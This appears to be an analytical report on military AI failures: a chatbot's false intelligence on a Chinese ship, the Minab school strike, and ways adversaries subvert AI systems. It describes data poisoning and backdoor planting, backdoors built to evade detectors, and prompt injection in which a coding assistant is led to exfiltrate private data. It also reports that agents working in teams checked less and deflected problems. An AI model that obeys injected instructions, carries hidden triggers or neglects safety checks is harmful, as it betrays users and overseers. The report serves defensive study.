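| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding plan |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
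| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | CNN could not find out, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond to a later request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Four people familiar with the episode agree on the outline, which makes it credible, but the claim that it "almost started a war" is one person's judgement.

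The public accounts do not show whether the chatbot expressed any doubt about the cargo. If it did, the doubt had no visible effect on the people who planned the operation. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have described the episode as a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning that the model made something up. A false document planted where the chatbot would find it could have led to the same report, but no public account says that investigators considered planted data and ruled it out. CNN mentioned analysts' long-standing fear that corrupted data could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation, but only as a general worry.

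Slack saved the operation, because a cargo ship takes hours or days to get anywhere and officials had time to reread the intelligence. The Patriot crews did not have that time. There were few checks earlier in the chain. According to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, told Feng that the remedy is the old practice of checking information against several sources, which is sensible provided the sources don't all come from the same chatbot.

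### The school in Minab

The senators also asked for an investigation into a much worse event. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

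Reported death tolls differ. A 13 July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) to Hegseth and the head of Central Command cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, gave a total of 168 that month in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation in September counted at least 123 children killed.

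President Trump at first blamed Iran. By March, Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams quotes. The forces had been attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building.

In June, Bloomberg's sources explained how the building had stayed on the target list. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst had noticed that the site, which the military listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, was an elementary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes. The analyst's superiors missed the update, and it never reached the commanders. At least two databases of analysts' comments on imagery were not linked to the official one.

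Whether AI played any part is still disputed. Bloomberg's June explanation does not depend on AI, because a human planner would have found the same "naval facility" in the official database. But in September, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. The senators described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data, but they were citing public reports. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the material they released does not establish what happened.

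The two Bloomberg accounts are compatible, because AI could have mattered without introducing the error. Erfan writes that the targeting system did work that used to take human analysts hours, and in those hours someone might have looked at a recent image and recognised a school. On this reading, the military's databases were too poorly connected for a correction to pass between them, and its targeting process had so little slack that an old mistake could quickly lead to a missile strike.

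The official findings could settle the question, but the internal review was still unreleased when Bloomberg reported on it in September. Central Command's investigation reportedly finished in April. In July, CNN reported that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Without those documents, the only evidence for AI's role is what unnamed officials told one news organisation.

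### Teams of AI agents

People passed along the false report about the Chinese ship, but AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, increasingly pass work to one another. Adding agents to check that work does not necessarily make it safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, it traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team.

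Sagan had described the same weakness in human organisations. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on guarding nuclear facilities, he argued that extra guards can make a site less safe. Each guard may assume that another will deal with a problem, common-mode failures can defeat the extra guards as well, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

The agent study covers office work, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a team of military agents would miss a bad coordinate. Its tasks involved no enemy, no weapons and presumably far less time pressure than an air defence crew faces. The mechanism still seems likely to carry over, because it requires only that several agents share a task and none is clearly responsible for checking. Armed forces may have an advantage here, since a chain of command assigns responsibility, much as having a safety lead does. But assigning responsibility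 does not guarantee that errors are caught, as the report on the Chinese ship had an identifiable author and still went out with the error in it.

### Does Perrow's theory fit AI?

Several researchers think normal accident theory fits AI well. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, argued that even narrow AI applications are often part of opaque, tightly coupled networks in complex or competitive environments, where failures can cascade quickly and are hard to contain or even detect in time. Competition matters here because a military that fears falling behind has a reason to remove the pauses that would let people catch a mistake. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expected coupling to tighten as algorithms increasingly interact with each other directly, and concluded that a normal accident involving AI was only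 a matter of time.

The main objection is that most AI failures are much more ordinary than this. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that many deployed AI systems don't work, and that debate about AI's harms too often assumes they do. Unanticipated interactions, the category closest to Perrow's normal accidents, are only one of the many types of failure they list, along with impossible tasks, design errors, missing safety features and exaggerated claims by vendors.

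The two cases from 2026 mostly support the objection. Chatbots had long been notorious for inventing facts when an analyst asked one about a cargo, and anyone could have foreseen that an unchecked answer might end up in a report. If CNN's account is right, the ship incident was a near miss involving a component failure and a human mistake. Minab involved more failures at once, but Bloomberg's sources called the gaps between the databases "significant and longstanding", so at least some people could have predicted the danger.

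Perrow's defenders can reply that "human mistake" explains very little here. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give leading models to three million civilian and military personnel. With that many users and no common standard for checking, somebody was bound to pass on a false answer eventually, even if each individual was fairly careful. This is a good argument against blaming the analyst, but it doesn't make the incident a normal accident, because planners can guard against an error they can predict, for instance by labelling AI-generated text and connecting the databases.

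Normal accident theory applies better to failures in which every component behaves as intended but the combination still goes wrong. The 2010 market crash was close to this, and it involved fairly simple programs. Both 2026 cases were different because someone could identify a particular false statement and trace its source, at least roughly.

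## How an adversary can make a military AI system fail

Everyone in the control room at Three Mile Island wanted the reactor to work. Perrow's theory takes this for granted, but in war somebody else is trying to make the system fail. Scharre points out that adversaries are the whole reason military systems exist, and lists what competition adds to the ordinary causes of failure:

- incomplete information
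- a faster pace of interactions
- unanticipated interactions between opposing systems
- hacking
- spoofing
- "behavioral hacking", or exploiting a system's predictable behaviour

The first three can cause trouble even if nobody attacks the system. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles in 1983, for example, Soviet officers could not have relied on a denial from the Pentagon over the hotline, because the Americans would also have denied a real attack.

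In behavioural hacking, an enemy learns that a system always reacts to some situation in the same way, and then creates that situation. This requires no access to the system and may not involve any false signals. Scharre thought enemies would have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons against the side using them. A soldier who heard a radio order to attack friendly troops would probably recognise it as a trick, but an autonomous weapon would lack the context to do so. Some current AI models could flag such an order as suspicious, though a well-written one can also deceive them.

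### Points of entry

An enemy has six main ways into an AI-enabled system.

| Point of entry | What the adversary touches | What the operator sees | What trace remains | Malfunction it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and sensors | Satellite navigation, radio links, radar returns | A lost link, a wrong position or a false track | Recordings of the signal, perhaps wreckage | Radio noise or a faulty receiver |
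| The scene itself | Decoys, paint, camouflage, added objects | A confident detection of the wrong thing, or no detection | The object, if someone can reach it, and the stored image | Distribution shift |
| Training data | Examples or labels, perhaps years before use | A model that passed its tests and now makes odd mistakes | The altered examples, if the developer kept the data | Mislabelled data or gradual drift |
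| The model and its supply chain | A public model or software library that developers reuse | The same mistake in several systems | Differences from a trusted copy, if one exists | A design flaw causing a common-mode failure |
| Text a language model reads | Documents, messages, web pages | A fluent but false summary, or an action nobody requested | The text, if the system logs what the model read | A model making something up |
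| The surrounding network | Data in transit, stored files, settings | Plausible outputs based on altered inputs | Access logs and malware, unless the intruder deletes them | A software bug or wrong setting |

Many of these traces exist only if someone was already keeping records. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expected that people could analyse most machine-speed engagements only afterwards. They therefore wanted military models to record their inputs in a form that investigators could link to the resulting actions.

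### Signals

The war in Ukraine has produced many suspected cases of the first kind. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones meant for targets in Russia hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, damaging four empty tanks. Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the incident. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, quotes the Ukrainian foreign minister's explanation that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting" the drones. It is unclear whether these drones carried any AI, but any system that takes its position from satellites has the same weakness.

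The foreign minister had an obvious interest in blaming Russia for his own country's drones, and his government was less certain in October, when another one crashed in Lithuania. The foreign ministry said only that Russian electronic warfare may have redirected it (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on a single night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

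"Diverting" a drone could also mean either that Russia jams signals to protect a port and leaves the drone to wander, or that it uses spoofing to steer the drone into a NATO country. In September, Lithuania's president said that Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently pushed a Russian drone off course and into his country's airspace, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). Ukraine had no obvious reason to want it there. So even when jamming is the cause, where a drone comes down is weak evidence of where anyone wanted it to go.

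Sometimes a crash leaves almost nothing to examine. A drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on 25 March, and by May the press was describing it as Ukrainian. Estonian prosecutors consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a technical examination, but closed the case in October without establishing whose drone it was. The collision and explosion had destroyed too much of it, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). The prosecutors found no grounds to think anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia.

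### Altered scenes

An enemy can also change what the sensors are looking at. Decoys are the traditional method. A newer one is the *adversarial attack*, which uses a pattern calculated to make a model misread an image that a person would read correctly.

In the laboratory these attacks work well, even for an attacker who knows little about the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) attacked a simple image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time. With full knowledge of the model, they cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. When they had to guess its design and build their own training data, they still cut it to 18 per cent, which suggests that keeping a model secret gives only limited protection. They nevertheless found many adversarial attacks impractical in the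 field.

Next, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Such patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in a digital test. On the real Jeep, they stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. To work at the distances typical of military surveillance aircraft, the patterns might have to be as big as football fields. They would also have to work continuously to hide a moving vehicle. Even if a pattern worked in 99 per cent of frames, the model would correctly identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it.

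The researchers got a similar result with radar. When they simulated putting foot-wide metal reflectors on military vehicles, a detection model's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56 per cent. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which might well draw a human analyst's attention.

In these experiments, the researchers tested only ways to hide objects and left decoys for future work. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how easily an enemy could make a model detect a target that isn't there, which is the more important case for fratricide.

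### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. It can plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that leaves out the trigger, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test.

Earlier work on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. An attacker would then need more poisoned documents to attack a larger model, because larger models train on more data. To test this assumption, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had 600 million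 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones were generally trained on more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

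The researchers found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the total in *fine-tuning*, the later training that adapts an existing model to a task. A hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The backdoor in these experiments was more dangerous, because its trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

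Clean data can even help the attacker, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment with a small program that reads handwritten digits, they added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The program learned to read these digits as 7 whenever they had the patch. It misread the digits that had never been poisoned (5, 6, 8 and 9) as 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that rate rose to 60.5 per cent, although the program still almost never made the mistake when the patch was absent.

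The effect was stronger in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael, but it never did. After they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered such prompts in German 72 per cent of the time.

The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. The trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the strange behaviour, and training favours the task. Clean examples show the same task without the strange behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

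*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*N* + *c*/(*a* + *qM*))

*N* is the number of poisoned examples and *M* the number of clean ones. *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constant *a* stands for training's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and *c* for its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *N* = 5,000, *L* is about 3 per cent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76 per cent, but adding any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide, since it doesn't account for why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data.

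This is a kind of interactive complexity in the training data. An inspector could train a test model on a suspect batch, find almost nothing wrong and approve the batch. The developer would then mix it with clean data, which would complete the backdoor.

Neither study tested a military model. Souly and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, and they found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened one of them. Clarke and colleagues used small models, and their only image classifier read handwritten digits. In both studies the researchers inserted the poison themselves, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it into the training set. That is feasible for text from the public web but presumably much harder for a military's own classified images. A backdoor in a targeting model would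 also need a trigger that a distant camera can see, and visibility was the problem with the patterns on the Jeep.

Documented cases of data poisoning against armed forces are hard to find. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but its four main cases are a chatbot, some public datasets, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a medical model for the drug warfarin. Only the propaganda network is linked to a state, and Hershkovitz says only that its material may enter AI systems. The lack of military cases is only somewhat reassuring, because successful poisoning might go unnoticed. Hershkovitz expects the damage to forecasting models for supplies and maintenance to look like "natural drift".

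### Models, text and networks

According to Hershkovitz, defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models instead of training their own from scratch, so tampering with a popular model could affect many systems at once, including classified ones that the attacker could never reach directly.

An attacker may be able to make a military AI system fail without tampering with it. Feldman and colleagues observed that an enemy can download a public model and study it for weaknesses. Adapting the model for military use changes only a small part of it, so those weaknesses would probably survive. An investigator who compared the military's copy with the original would find no sign of sabotage, because the attacker had not altered either one.

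Language models give an adversary another way to attack, because they receive instructions and reading material in the same form. National CIO Review's *Security in 2026* gives the example of a message on a software-development site containing a hidden instruction for an AI coding assistant to copy private data and send it elsewhere. Because the instruction is part of ordinary content, the assistant may treat it as a legitimate command. In intelligence work, the enemy writes much of what a model reads, such as intercepted messages that an analyst asks it to summarise, and could hide instructions there in the same way.

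An adversary can make a system give false answers by planting false documents, without hiding any commands in them. Some systems look up documents before they answer, and Hershkovitz warns that they can retrieve false material with high confidence. To the reader, the result looks the same as something the model made up. Investigators could tell the difference if the system had saved the documents it retrieved, but not from a log of its answers alone.

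An enemy who has broken into the surrounding network may not need to attack the model itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that for an attacker with this access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. An intruder could alter images before they reach the model, or change the score above which the system labels something a target. Inspecting the model later would not reveal the tampering, because the model would be unchanged. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against "many (probably most)" attacks on AI.

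### Attacks that set off existing faults

Adversaries seldom have to create a fault, because complex systems already contain many. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of weakness in generative AI. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws and often arise from the learning process itself. Feldman and colleagues drew explicitly on Perrow to argue that the unexamined regions of a neural network are prone to normal accidents. They predicted that finding and exploiting these weaknesses would become "a permanent feature of military strategy".

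A civilian accident that Zhang and colleagues analysed illustrates such a weakness. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but if a weapon had the same flaw, an enemy could exploit it with anything that was hard to classify consistently.

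The same point applies to backdoors. Hershkovitz describes an experiment in which a small sticker made vision models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and notes that such a sticker could work on a poisoned model or a merely brittle one. Someone uses the sticker deliberately in both cases, but the weakness was planted only in the poisoned model.

Scharre finds both accident and manipulation in the 2010 market crash. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using automated trading to manipulate the market, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud. A senior regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Other researchers have found that several causes acted together. If the regulator was right, the trader helped trigger programs that were already liable to send prices into a spiral.

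In 2003, Patriot shot down an F/A-18 after friendly radars produced a false missile track. In principle, an Iraqi jammer could have produced that track instead, and the same events could have followed.

The shootdown would have been both a normal accident and an attack if an Iraqi jammer had contributed to it. "Normal accident" describes how a failure developed, whoever started it, while the choice between "interference" and "malfunction" depends on whether an adversary meant the system to fail. The adversary need not have foreseen the result. A jammer crew that only wanted to blind a radar could cause a fratricide without ever knowing it.

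Enemy jamming and a flaw in the system, such as a software bug, can contribute to the same failure, so an investigator who finds one hasn't ruled out the other. Even if Russia did divert the drones that hit Rēzekne, Ukraine's engineers could still ask whether a drone that has lost its way should stay armed.

### Cheaper attacks

Militaries should arguably worry less about subverted models, because an enemy usually has easier options, such as jamming the radio link, putting out decoys or shooting at the system. In 2003, an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and destroyed its radar, which required no knowledge of the battery's software.

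Zhang and colleagues compared crude and sophisticated methods of attacking software that identifies speakers by their voices. The software was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings. The sophisticated method, a mathematically designed disturbance too faint for a listener to notice, reduced this to 70 per cent. Plain static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the sophisticated method was designed for transcription software. Still, the crude methods need far less knowledge of the target, and static also occurs naturally.

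The researchers make a similar argument about radar. Someone with a transmitter that can insert false objects into a radar image can fool human analysts as well, and so has no reason to settle for a disturbance that fools only the AI. An enemy who has broken into the network to alter a model's inputs could also do more destructive things there. Attacks on a model may also stop working quickly, because defenders who notice one can often retrain the model against it.

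I find no good answer to this objection for open warfare, where an enemy has little reason to hide.

 

It is weaker in peacetime or in a crisis, when shooting at a system would start a war the attacker may want to avoid. Subverting a model is slow and uncertain, but a compromise in one shared component might affect a whole fleet, stay dormant until needed and then pass for a malfunction. Senator Gallego fears that an adversary could use a friendly-fire incident to make the United States lose its bases in an allied country. The adversary would need the Americans to be blamed, so a missile or an obvious jammer would not work.

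## Why malfunction and interference look alike, and how to weigh the evidence

An adversary who wants the Americans blamed for a friendly-fire incident needs investigators to attribute it to a malfunction. Investigators might well do so, because most of what they find after an accident could have come from either malfunction or interference. Evidence helps distinguish the two only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable it is. Suppose 30 per cent of enemy-caused failures begin with a lost radio link, and 10 per cent of malfunctions do. A lost link then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of interference. If both figures were 10 per cent, the ratio would be 1 and a lost link would not help investigators distinguish the two causes.

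### One symptom, several causes

Operators mostly see a failure through the system's outputs, and many causes can produce the same output. A drone can report the wrong position because someone is spoofing its satellite signal, its receiver is faulty, or a building is reflecting the signal. The output usually contains much less detail than the events that caused it. A Patriot screen shows a false missile track as one symbol, whether a neighbouring American radar or a jammer caused it.

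Models that misbehave only under unusual conditions raise the same problem. Microsoft's announcement *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduced a scanner that checks language models for tampering, says that "malicious activities or benign failures" can both leave a model that works normally in most cases but changes under specific conditions. If a targeting model misidentifies trucks only when they have snow on them, someone may have planted a backdoor triggered by snow, or the training photographs may have contained no snowy trucks.

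### Imitating a known fault

An attacker can often choose what the failure will look like, and the best disguise is a fault the victim already has, such as the *Gettysburg*'s unreliable IFF. Anyone can now read about that ship's faults in the Navy's published investigation.

Imitating a common fault does not completely disguise interference. If one fault makes up 40 per cent of malfunctions and attackers imitate it every time, seeing that fault favours interference by a likelihood ratio of 2.5 (1/0.4). To bring the ratio down to 1, attackers would have to imitate each fault about as often as it occurs among malfunctions, and most faults would not serve their purpose.

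Attackers also want a failure to happen at a useful moment, so timing can be a clue to interference. It is a weaker clue than it seems, because systems are under the most strain then. The *Gettysburg*'s problems combined as jets returned from the group's first strikes, although no enemy had planned it.

Allowing for disguise can also make a bad theory hard to disprove. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. Perrow (2008), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, attributes the error to a mistaken compass setting, but mentions a conspiracy theory that the change of course was deliberate and disguised to look accidental on the flight recorder. A recording of a mistaken setting is equally likely under both accounts, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and any support for the conspiracy theory must come from elsewhere.

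### Failures nobody can reproduce

Engineers usually confirm the cause of a failure by reproducing the failure, which is hard when it depended on several things coinciding. Perrow's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed patients with massive overdoses. An upgrade let operators type faster than the machine's older parts could keep up with, and investigators needed weeks of trials to discover this. A manager at the chipmaker Intel told Perrow that two laboratories running "exactly the same test" very often don't get the same failure, and may need weeks to do so.

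Reproducing an accident is harder for military investigators. They would need the same weather, friendly radars and enemy transmitters, and the software may have changed since the accident. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time.

Reproducing an accident shows that a malfunction could have caused it, but an attacker may still have triggered the fault. Failing to reproduce it is weak evidence of an attack. For example, if engineers could reproduce 60 per cent of malfunctions and 20 per cent of attacks, a failure to reproduce an accident would be twice as likely after an attack as after a malfunction (a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2).

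### No faulty line of code

In an ordinary program, investigators can often find the faulty instruction. The Patriot timing error at Dhahran occurred because programmers left out a necessary call to another part of the program at one place in an upgrade. Once investigators find such an error, they can look up who wrote that code and when, and judge whether it looks like an honest mistake.

A trained model has no such line. The closest equivalent is a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the bad behaviour, and even that can mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. The study built its test around a known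 trigger, whereas an accident investigator doesn't know whether there is one.

Even a complete account of the mechanism would not identify who created it. A software project's history records who changed each line, but training adjusts a model's parameters together, and none of them shows who supplied a poisoned example.

### What cryptographers have proved

For some models, tampering is hard to detect for mathematical reasons. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it make the model give any answer it wants by changing the input very slightly. The paper calls such a backdoor *undetectable* if no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained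 one noticeably better than by guessing.

How widely the result applies depends on whether the customer can only run the model on chosen inputs or can also inspect its internal numbers and training data.

| What the customer can do | Models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Inspect everything | Random Fourier features, a method that transforms data with randomly chosen waves | A lattice problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
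| Inspect everything | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | A statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard |

The proof for testing relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model, then hides a message and its signature in tiny changes to an input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company chose. A tester without the key can't find any input on which the tampered model and the original differ, because that would mean forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a customer who can open the model will easily find the checker.

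Hiding a backdoor from inspection is harder. In the one-layer network, honest training draws the weights of each hidden unit at random from a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, written *N*(0, *I*). The dishonest company draws them from

*N*(0, *I* + *θνν*ᵀ)

which is slightly wider along one secret direction, *ν*. The number *θ* sets how much wider, and *ν* has few non-zero entries. To trigger the backdoor, the company adds a little of *ν* to the input. An inspector has to notice a faint excess of variation without knowing where to look, and the number of possible directions is enormous. This is the Sparse PCA problem, and its difficulty follows from another conjecture, about finding hidden clusters in random networks.

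Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though secure software updates also depend on digital signatures being hard to forge. The larger limitation is that the proofs for full inspection cover only two simple kinds of model, which are unlikely to be used in a missile. The proofs also require an attacker who controls the training, and someone who can only add bad examples to the data has much less power.

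Where the theorem applies, any feasible inspection gives nearly the same results for tampered and untampered models, so a clean result barely changes the odds of sabotage.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Later work has tried to extend the theorem to models that people actually use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for pre-trained image classifiers, again assuming that Sparse PCA is hard. Three existing detectors did little better than chance against its attack. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof's "clean" model already has random noise added to its weights, which is not what an honest developer would deliver.

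Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that their own attack is undetectable. It is still more worrying for an investigator. Any network that can tell two classes apart must contain an internal direction that separates them. They strengthened such a direction and then calculated a disturbance that pushed images along it, from one class into the other. They argue that these channels "need not be planted, only identified". If so, finding one would not by itself be evidence of tampering, because every trained classifier has them.

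An investigator has a better chance of detecting a backdoor that was planted through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, an investigator can run the same training on similar examples and learn to recognise it too. An attacker cannot prevent this by making the trigger too complicated to learn, because the model would not learn it either. But the investigator needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, which may be hundreds, and a single accident provides at most one.

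Practical detectors work quite well on some backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 models are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18, and a flag from it would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

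The scanner lets the model generate text freely, in the hope that it will reproduce some of the poisoned examples it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested enough clean models to give a usable likelihood ratio. A script summarised on one page how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights, and a language model read the page along with a description of the fine-tuning's purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 models that had a backdoor for redirecting web requests, and 7 of 320 clean ones. A flag was therefore about 39 times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one, although with only seven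 false alarms the true ratio could easily be half or double that. When the description said that the customer had asked for the redirection, the language model flagged only one of the 47. The weight changes were the same, but they were an attack only if nobody had asked for them.

The method flagged none of the 48 models backdoored with a common, cheaper kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small extra matrices. A clean report on a model fine-tuned this way would therefore not be evidence that it is free of backdoors. Comparing the models' outputs on six ordinary tasks identified 41 of the 48.

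Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ran such a test on a similar technique, which reads part of the trigger phrase directly from the weights. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised those layers, the technique succeeded on 0 of 16 models. Disguising the layers with random noise did not weaken the backdoor. This matters more for armed forces than for most users, because their attackers may be intelligence services that read the same papers. A benchmark study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably identified the backdoor.

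An operator may not need to know whether a fault was planted in order to correct for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its simplest example is an addition program that gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To add *x* and *y*, the operator picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two answers. Each of the three computations has about a 15 per cent chance of error, so the result is right about 61 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of *u* is almost always right. The program never receives the original question, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer to that question gains nothing.

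The researchers proved that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear ones. Recognising a missile launcher in a photograph may not be such a task. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) showed, under a somewhat different definition, that defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden. Cleaning a model may also destroy evidence that investigators need, so someone should keep an untouched copy.

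### The 2010 flash crash

Researchers still disagree about what caused the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, even though they had better records than most military inquiries can expect, including orders time-stamped to the millisecond. The trader prosecutors eventually charged was a private individual, so this was not interference by a foreign state, but the problem of separating manipulation from malfunction is the same.

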